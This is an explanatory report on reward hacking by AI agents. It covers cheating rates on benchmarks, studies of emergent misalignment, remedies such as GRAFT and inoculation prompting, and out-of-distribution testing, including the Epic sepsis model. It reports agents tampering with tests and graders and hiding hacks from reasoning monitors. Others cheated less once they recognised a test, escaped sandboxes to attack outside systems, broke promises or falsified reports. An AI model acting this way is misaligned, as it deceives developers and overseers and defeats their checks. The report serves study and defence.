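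Twenty-five scenarios with five runs each make 125 runs, so a score of 0.8% corresponds to one run with cheating. Some scenarios may have more than one variant, which would increase the total. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be almost zero to 4.4% for a score of 0.8%, and about 4% to 14% for a score of 8.0%. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

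The tracker therefore shows a clear difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it cannot establish that Astra cheats less than Claude Opus 5.5, whose published interval is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### From early cases to the UK's measurements

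In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, reported that models had cheated on its software development and AI research tasks. They changed the tests or the scoring code, or found the answer that the grader used to check their work. The CAISI page quotes METR as saying that such attempts were "often successful". It also reports that Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers, and that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. METR's examples showed that capable agents cheat without being prompted to, but not how often they do so.

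By July 2026 the UK institute had a systematic count. It used a language-model monitor to search the transcripts of hacking tasks for any action that was out of scope or against the rules, whether or not it worked. The Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives the results, with counts out of 475 runs for the three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
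| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 7.8% |

With samples of this size, chance could explain the differences between the OpenAI models but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and it attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

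When asked about their conduct, the models did not always admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

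AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and knows of no case where cheating inflated them. Such reviews take time and cannot always make an affected result usable. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the benchmark gives the answer away

A score can be inflated without the model cheating. An agent runs inside other software, often called a scaffold or harness, which supplies its instructions, tools and memory. If the harness puts the answer into those instructions, the model can pass by following them. The score is then not a valid measure of skill, but the fault lies with whoever built or configured the harness. Researchers should therefore count such runs as invalid passes but not as cheating by the model.

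In a mixed case at CAISI, someone accidentally left a Cybench solution in a configuration file and agents found it. The evaluators supplied the answer, but the agents still had to look for it. Transcripts can help distinguish these cases if they include everything the harness gave the model as well as the model's actions.

An audit can also examine the benchmark itself, regardless of how any particular model normally behaves. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw and built BenchJack, a tool that searches benchmarks for them. They found that an agent could pass leading agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

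Given that finding, a high score on those benchmarks cannot by itself rule out cheating, so evaluators need to look at the transcripts or repair the benchmark. The finding does not mean that the published scores came from cheating. Wang and colleagues argue for designing benchmarks to be secure from the start and offer a checklist for doing so.

### Why the rates are not comparable

A cheating rate depends on how often the tasks offer a shortcut as well as on how readily the agent takes it. An agent that takes half of all available shortcuts will cheat on 5% of tasks if one task in ten has a shortcut, and on 50% if they all do. The studies also count different things:

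| Study | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | All logs | Cheating that led to a pass |
| Kouremetis, main figure | Passes | Any sign of cheating in a run that passed |
| ImpossibleBench | Impossible tasks | Any pass |
| Thaman | All steps and chains of steps | Any of six exploits, even if the answer is right |
| Gray Swan | All runs, averaged by scenario | Gaming the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary |
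| UK AISI | All runs | Any attempt to go out of scope or break the rules |

Measured cheating rates for the same model can differ widely between tests. Gray Swan gives Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 the same rate, 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark of planted temptations on which Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. Both results can be right, since one test may contain more of the situations in which Opus cheats.

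*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that models were sensitive to simple variants of the instructions, and warns that such evaluations are noisy and easy to game. A developer could obtain a low rate of cheating by choosing favourable wording. Results from a single set of instructions are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a company where every employee writes their own.

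Most of these tests also run one agent at a time, but agents can behave differently around other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In one experiment, agents that rarely cheated alone could see a teammate's submission. Of these agents, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

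Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheating submission accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing agents one at a time may therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat in teams that share their work.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents also cheat outside the laboratory. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They escaped their test environment and attacked the Hugging Face platform.

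### Do newer models cheat less?

Comparisons between models on the same test avoid most of these problems, and some show a large improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, a difference that is probably real. Google's Gemini 4 models had rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference much too large to be chance.

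Not every newer model has improved. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did not outperform GPT-5.5 by more than chance could explain. In a different test, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, carried out forbidden attacks more often than either of them. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity to see what the model itself would attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, was released after GPT-6 Astra, so both results could be accurate.

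All 13 models in Thaman's study cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The two models that never cheated on the standard tasks did so 1.2% and 1.8% of the time on the harder ones. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but it is very unlikely that all 13 rates would rise by chance.

The order of the models hardly changed, so an easy test may be a fair guide to which model cheats less but a poor guide to how much each will cheat on difficult work. Thaman tested nothing newer than the Claude 4.5 models. It would be reasonable to expect a similar rise for GPT-6.2 Astra, but no published measurements of this kind have shown one yet.

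It also takes many runs to show that an agent cheats very rarely. If an agent completes n independent runs without cheating, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of cheating is roughly 3/n. For example, 125 clean runs are consistent with a true rate as high as 2.4%. To show that a model cheats less than once in 1,000 tasks, an evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs, far more than any model received in the studies of individual models above.

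Even that many runs would not be enough if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In November 2026 peralice added one line to a task with an obvious shortcut, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model also cheated less than the older one without the added line, so recognising a test does not explain the whole improvement. The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, the rates most relevant to users will come from tasks that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

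## What reward hacking teaches a model, and how training can limit it

Rewarding a shortcut makes it more common. The model may learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, and use it only where it has worked before. It may also learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which could carry over to tasks unrelated to code.

### From coding shortcuts to other misconduct

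Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears in areas unrelated to the narrow misbehaviour a model has learned. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied how cheating on coding tasks can produce it. They first taught a model three ways to fool the software that tests code, either through its instructions or through further training on synthetic documents. A program can end the test run early with a success signal, return an object that counts as equal to any answer, or change how the software reports failures.

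The model then began to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and did so more often as training continued. Its later misconduct included deception and sabotaging research. In some cases its reasoning was misaligned even though its final answer looked safe. The conditions were partly artificial, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and the tasks allowed them. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to this.

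Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, repeated the coding stage with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all four learned to cheat. When the instructions prohibited the tricks, the models still cheated, but later and less often. Among the models that had learned the tricks from documents, the written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of the hacks by the Llama and Gemma models.

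Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises a later, more realistic experiment. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments, each of which had either led to reward hacking in at least one real training run or proved hackable on review. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside infrastructure, tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so no real system was harmed.

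The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. This links the change to training on the 80 environments, but doesn't isolate the effect of the cheating. A stricter control would have been to train the model on the same tasks with sound graders. The experiment also used a higher concentration of flawed environments than a normal training mixture, so it is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

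### Does more training make a model follow its grader?

A model's behaviour rarely shows whether it is doing what its developers want or what its grader rewards, because in most training tasks the two agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, use the term "reward-seeking" for how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

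They wrote thousands of synthetic articles, memos and transcripts about a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same coding tasks. For a style f, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users oppose it) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader opposes it)

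A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over users'. The documents must give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable than putting it in the documents, since a capable model might recognise a test and choose the answer that looks good.

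To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever party the grader was set against. Gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The change was therefore specific to the grader rather than a general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described.

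The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding completion and the other honesty. The table gives the share of runs with a broken promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
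|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion was not what made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty removed most of the dishonesty. The model's good behaviour thus depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

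Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that others had trained to hack rewards. Hacking and reward-seeking rose together in both. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of why such traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate when training is varied enough, even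 if it starts out very rare.

For example, suppose a model gives a weight of 0.01 to a trick that works in only one environment and a weight of 0.0001 to reward-seeking, and each round of training doubles the weight of any strategy that works there. After 20 rounds in that environment, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the trick's weight is still 100 times as large. If the 20 rounds are instead split evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick's weight doubles only twice, to 0.04, while the weight of reward-seeking, which works in all of them, doubles 20 times, to about 105.

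The same argument applies to honest skills that work everywhere, such as arithmetic or careful checking. Variety in training therefore favours general strategies, desirable or not, over those that work only on particular tasks. This variety becomes dangerous when graders make mistakes that a reward-seeking model can exploit and an honest one will not.

### Shortcuts that pass between agents

A shortcut can also spread without any further training. Hu and colleagues used two of their cheating models as sources of example code for agents based on 14 models. Each agent read several programs that had passed the faulty tests on other tasks, then wrote its own program for a new task. In a second version, an agent whose program failed received the error report and could try again. These are the shares that cheated after reading ten examples from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

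| Model | First attempt | During feedback, if the first attempt failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The two columns cover different cases, so the lower figure for Claude Opus 4.7 does not mean that feedback made it more honest. The result for GPT-5.5 shows that a test of first attempts alone can miss most of the problem. A low rate may also mean that a model is too weak to copy a trick it would otherwise use.

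Hu and colleagues derive a condition for a hack to spread along a chain of agents. Each agent reads k passing programs from the agent before it. Let θ be the chance that it cheats after reading exactly one hacked program, and u its chance of passing when it has read none. If a small share x of the passing programs are hacks, about k·x of those each agent reads will be hacks, so about k·x·θ of its attempts will be too. Dividing by u gives their share of the next agent's passing programs:

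next share ≈ (kθ/u) × x

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, an agent that passes 80% of its tasks multiplies the share by 0.625, and the hack dies out. On harder tasks, where it passes 25%, the share doubles at each step until it is no longer small. In one experimental chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, the hack became more common. The agents also added comments to justify it, and these grew more persuasive along the chain.

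Hacking also spread from one role to another. When the cheating Qwen model wrote plans for other agents to implement, every model that received them produced some hacks, while plans from a clean copy of the model led to almost none. However, the agents' parameters never changed, and some of the copied files looked like ordinary test infrastructure. These results, like Vaid's on accepted cheats, concern imitation within a team and do not show that the copying agents acquired a lasting tendency to seek reward.

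### Is the habit confined to test-like settings?

A narrower reading is that training teaches a model to pursue reward from the grader mainly where the work resembles a test. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. During o3's training, reward-seeking rose clearly on short Python problems and the broken-promise task, but the results were smaller and mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises, and the researchers do not know why.

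In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. This is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces a reward-seeker, but it does not overturn the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently.

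Real incidents have not settled the matter either. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company suspects that flawed training environments were partly responsible. But the models were taking cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards off, so the cases fit both interpretations.

A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with hackable graders and one with repaired graders. Researchers would then give both copies ordinary work with no sign of a grader. If the cheating is confined to test-like settings, the copies should behave alike on this work and differ only when the researchers add something like a visible scoring script. If the cheating has changed the model more generally, they should differ from the start. The work would have to look real, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated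 far less when peralice told it that it was in a benchmark.

Even on the narrower reading, the problem would not be harmless, because companies use coding agents in projects full of automated tests, so much ordinary software work resembles a test.

### Repairing tasks and graders

The most direct way to limit reward hacking is to remove the opportunity for it. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that did not mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour and changed the training environments.

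By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated each one only after it was fixed.

Anthropic believes this work is a major reason its public models did better in the simulations than the model trained on hackable environments. It has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the repairs. The repairs were also incomplete, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and other flaws went undetected. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour,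 including a hacking puzzle that cannot be solved within the rules.

### Stricter tests and code review

Developers can also make the grader harder to exploit. Hu and colleagues wrote a strict evaluator that runs a program outside the usual test software, calls its main function directly and compares the output with the expected answer as text. This blocks all three known tricks. When the instructions described the tricks, training raised the models' pass rate on the ordinary tests, but their pass rate under the strict evaluator stayed near zero.

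The researchers used the strict evaluator only to audit the models, so the experiment does not show what a model would learn if that evaluator determined its reward. The strict evaluator also ran the same test cases, so a program with the expected answers written into it could still pass. Such programs accounted for most of the Qwen models' strict passes in the document-trained runs. Hidden test cases would catch them, provided the agent cannot read those cases. Thaman's results with restricted file access suggest that preventing the agent from reading them is practical, at least during evaluation.

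Code review catches some of what tests miss. When Hu and colleagues asked agents to check their own work for cheating, every model cheated less, though most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewer models blocked most hacks, but even the best at catching hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers also accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed its tests.

### Penalising detected hacks

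Another approach is to leave the loophole open and subtract reward whenever a monitor detects a hack. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this penalty with other remedies on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model returns both a solution and the test that checks it, so it can cheat by replacing the test, weakening its rules or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only replaced tests.

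| Training method for Qwen3-8B | Share of attempts with a hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| No remedy | Most |
| Penalty for detected hacks | About 26% |
| Inoculation prompting | Reduced but not eliminated |
| GRAFT | Nearly zero |

Penalties can teach a model to hide its hacks. With the penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but learned to weaken the test's rules instead, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen a hack rate of zero even though the model was still hacking.

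Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the 26% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Discarding the flagged attempts instead of penalising them failed in the same way in six simpler environments.

### Permitting the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions but not the reward. If a model earns reward by cheating on a task whose instructions ask for honest work, it may learn to disregard instructions. If the training prompt asks for the shortcut, a model that takes it is following instructions, so it learns less disobedience. Developers remove that instruction after training. In an example from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a model was trained on demonstrations of test hacking with prompts that requested the hacks, and it did not learn to hack.

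Inoculation worked less well on Countdown-Code. Ward and colleagues tried several prompts, but even with the strongest, the model still hacked sometimes and solved fewer puzzles than the one trained with GRAFT. When only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation and GRAFT did equally well. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy and cite research in which it still led to unwanted behaviour in other settings.

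### Removing the parameters that learned to hack

GRAFT, the method that Ward and colleagues propose, lets the model learn the hack but tries to control where it stores what it has learned. The name stands for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning, and training works as follows:

1. Developers freeze a pre-trained model and add two small sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget".
2. The model attempts tasks with both sets switched on, and the grader rewards it as usual.
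3. If the monitor flags an attempt, the training update changes only the forget set, at double strength. Otherwise it changes both.
4. Alongside this, the model trains with the forget set switched off, usually on separate tasks that do not allow hacks.
5. After training, the developers delete the forget set.

Since the monitor never affects the reward on the main tasks, the model gains nothing there by evading it. On Countdown-Code, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts while both sets were active. Deleting the forget set cut this to nearly zero, and the hacks that the monitor could not detect never became common. One likely reason is that the model already got full reward from the detectable hack, so it had little to gain from finding another. In a version of the puzzle without loopholes, the final model solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. With the same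 two sets but no routing, hacking remained at about 22%.

The researchers also tried a version without reinforcement learning, training Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When the test prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the GRAFT model hacked in none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked in roughly 30%. With 99 tasks, the GRAFT model's true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper limit), and each method had only one training run. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely hacked, and the same model without routing solved more tasks.

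In the six simpler environments, where the model had only 135 million parameters, GRAFT often led to worse performance on the real task than penalties did. Honest attempts update both sets, so some of the useful skill may end up in the forget set and disappear with it. When the researchers left out step 4, performance fell to near zero in two of the six environments. The method can also leave hacks behind if what the forget set learns from detected hacks does not extend to undetected ones.

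All the reinforcement-learning tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single reply and monitors based on simple rules, so it is unknown whether GRAFT works for long agent tasks, or with the language-model monitors that a large developer would probably use. Developers with several monitors could combine routing and penalties, using the more reliable monitors to set penalties and the others only to route updates.

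## Testing a system on data unlike its training data

Repairing graders closes only the loopholes that developers have found. To look for others, developers can run an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data or tasks that differ from the training data in a chosen way. A shortcut usually depends on some detail of the training data or the grader used in training, so it tends to fail when that detail changes, while a real skill should mostly still work.

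### Three kinds of shift

Consider a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Its input x is a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results, and its label y is whether the patient develops sepsis. Developers train the model at one hospital, where cases follow a distribution P, and a second hospital, with a distribution Q, then starts to use it. The two hospitals can differ in several ways:

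- In covariate shift, P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y|x) = Q(y|x). The second hospital has older patients, but patients with the same measurements run the same risk in both places.
- In label shift, P(y) ≠ Q(y) but P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Sepsis is rarer at the second hospital, but the patients who have it look the same.
- In concept shift, P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). For example, the second hospital defines sepsis differently, so a patient with the same measurements may get a different label.

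Covariate shift can raise the average error without making the model worse for any patient. Suppose the model is wrong for 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, the average error rises from 7% to 11%. Developers can predict this from the old test results by weighting each age group's error rate by its new share of patients, provided the old data include enough patients in each group.

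Label shift changes the risk that goes with a given set of measurements, but Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [Q(sepsis) / Q(no sepsis)] / [P(sepsis) / P(no sepsis)]

If sepsis affects 7.1% of patients at the first hospital and 2.2% at the second, the odds of sepsis at the second are about 0.29 times the odds at the first. A patient whose risk would be 50% at the first hospital would have a risk of about 23% at the second.

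Concept shift cannot be corrected this way, because developers cannot tell from unlabelled records that the second hospital's doctors use a different definition. Someone has to label new cases. Moving a model between hospitals usually involves all of these changes at once, so developers need to test the model as well as calculate corrections.

### Designing an OOD test

Testers first decide which difference from the training data matters for their claim. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) recommends that an independent team compare the training and evaluation data with data from the place where the system will run. If the two differ mainly in the make of scanner, for instance, a test on patients of different ages would not show whether the system works with the new scanner. If it has the access, the team should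 also train and evaluate the model for itself in a realistic copy of that setting.

Testers hold out whole units of data, such as hospitals or months. For a claim about new hospitals, they keep every record from some hospitals out of training, and they need another held-out hospital for validation. For a claim about next year, they hold out the latest months. The number of held-out units limits the evidence, because even a million records from a single hospital describe only that hospital.

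Testers can alter familiar cases in a controlled way, for example by changing one requirement in a coding task and leaving the rest alone. If performance drops, the cause is easier to identify, but the change may not resemble those that occur in real use.

The report should give the scores on familiar and unfamiliar data, the gap between them, and the score of the worst group. If a model is right for 95% of a group that makes up nine tenths of patients and 60% of the remaining tenth, its average is 91.5%, and readers can't tell from that figure that it does much worse on the second group. When groups are small, though, the worst score may be low by chance. If the model's true accuracy is 90% on each of ten groups of 50 patients, the worst group will still score about 83% on average.

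### Tumour images from an unseen hospital

WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, made this kind of test common in research. One of the datasets, Camelyon17, contains small images taken from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the model must predict whether an image shows tumour tissue. The slides come from five hospitals, which differ in how they stain and scan tissue. The standard split has 302,436 training images from three hospitals, validation images from a fourth and 85,054 test images from the fifth.

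A standard neural network correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the training hospitals but only 70.3% of images from the fifth hospital. Accuracy at the fifth hospital varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. A single run could therefore have given a misleading estimate of the gap.

Part of the gap may come from an inflated score at the training hospitals. The new images from those hospitals were cut from the same slides as the training images, so the 93.2% is probably too high for new patients there. In a second experiment, Koh and colleagues added one of the unfamiliar hospital's ten slides to the training data, and average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The nine slides were no easier than before, so lack of exposure to that hospital's images explains a good part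 of the errors.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites put the model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of the cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

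Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, so the gap does not simply measure how the model coped with new patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Much of the gap could therefore be concept shift, as defined above.

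The model may also have relied on a shortcut, since its inputs included whether a patient was receiving antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order reflects the doctor's suspicion and comes too late to help. Unlike length of stay, an antibiotic order is available at the time of the prediction, so checking dates alone would not reveal the problem.

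In later tests, the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Little of the variation between results was due to chance. Individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a study of nine hospitals suggested such models may be most useful where patients are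 less severely ill.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on local records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

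| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original model ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, so differences between patients cannot explain the improvement. But the new version combined a new algorithm, a new definition and local training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also does not show how the new version would do at a hospital that skipped the local training.

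If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Even with suitable thresholds, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

The AUROCs may also be somewhat too high. Wong, Currey and colleagues left out 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. They also counted a patient as infected only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the model's alerts could have prompted some of those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the alerts had little effect on the count. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

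### Familiar coding tasks with small changes

Testers can change a familiar coding task and see whether an agent adapts. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of existing tasks and updates the tests and reference solutions to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that such small changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

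The tasks come from DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators had already tried to avoid contamination. Epoch AI says it contains 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects. The creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the solutions should not enter training data along with the projects' code. Agents work without internet access, and a program checks how the finished software behaves instead of comparing it with one solution.

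Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models on 89 tasks, making four attempts at each original task and two at each modified one:

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Modified tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Fall (percentage points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Kimi's failure rate almost doubled, from 16.2% to 32.0%. If every attempt is treated as independent, the 95% intervals for the fall in success rate are roughly 5 to 22 percentage points for DeepSeek and 8 to 24 for Kimi. Both falls are probably real, but the data are not enough to show that Kimi's is larger.

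Such a fall can be a sign of leakage. An agent that has memorised the solution to the original task may write it again and fail the new tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, kept following a hidden Terminal-Bench rule after researchers had changed the task to contradict it. The fall can also be a sign of reward hacking, if the agent has learned what a familiar grader checks and neglects everything else. Researchers can test for reward hacking directly by keeping the task and changing only the grader. Hu and colleagues did this with a strict evaluator, which rejected nearly all the programs written by models that had learned to exploit the ordinary tests.

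An out-of-distribution test does not detect every shortcut. A model that uses length of stay to predict deaths will also score well on another hospital's old records, and only a test on current patients, whose length of stay is not yet known, would expose the problem. An agent that has learned to look for the grader in any task may also find weaknesses in a new one, so a high score on an unfamiliar benchmark does not rule out cheating.

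### Are the new tasks just harder?

A model unaffected by leakage would also score lower if the modified tasks were harder, and an added requirement gives an agent one more way to fail. If Kimi K3.1 Pro met a new requirement in 81% of the attempts that would otherwise have passed, its score would fall from 83.8% to 68.0% for that reason alone. Using lowercase filenames is easy, but an agent can overlook the instruction through carelessness as well as habit.

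A new edition of a benchmark is often obviously harder than the previous one. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), every model compared scored lower on the new coding tasks than on version 1.1. But the new reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, the codebases are 25% larger, and the grading is stricter. Cognition intended the scores to be lower, and they are not evidence that version 1.1 had leaked.

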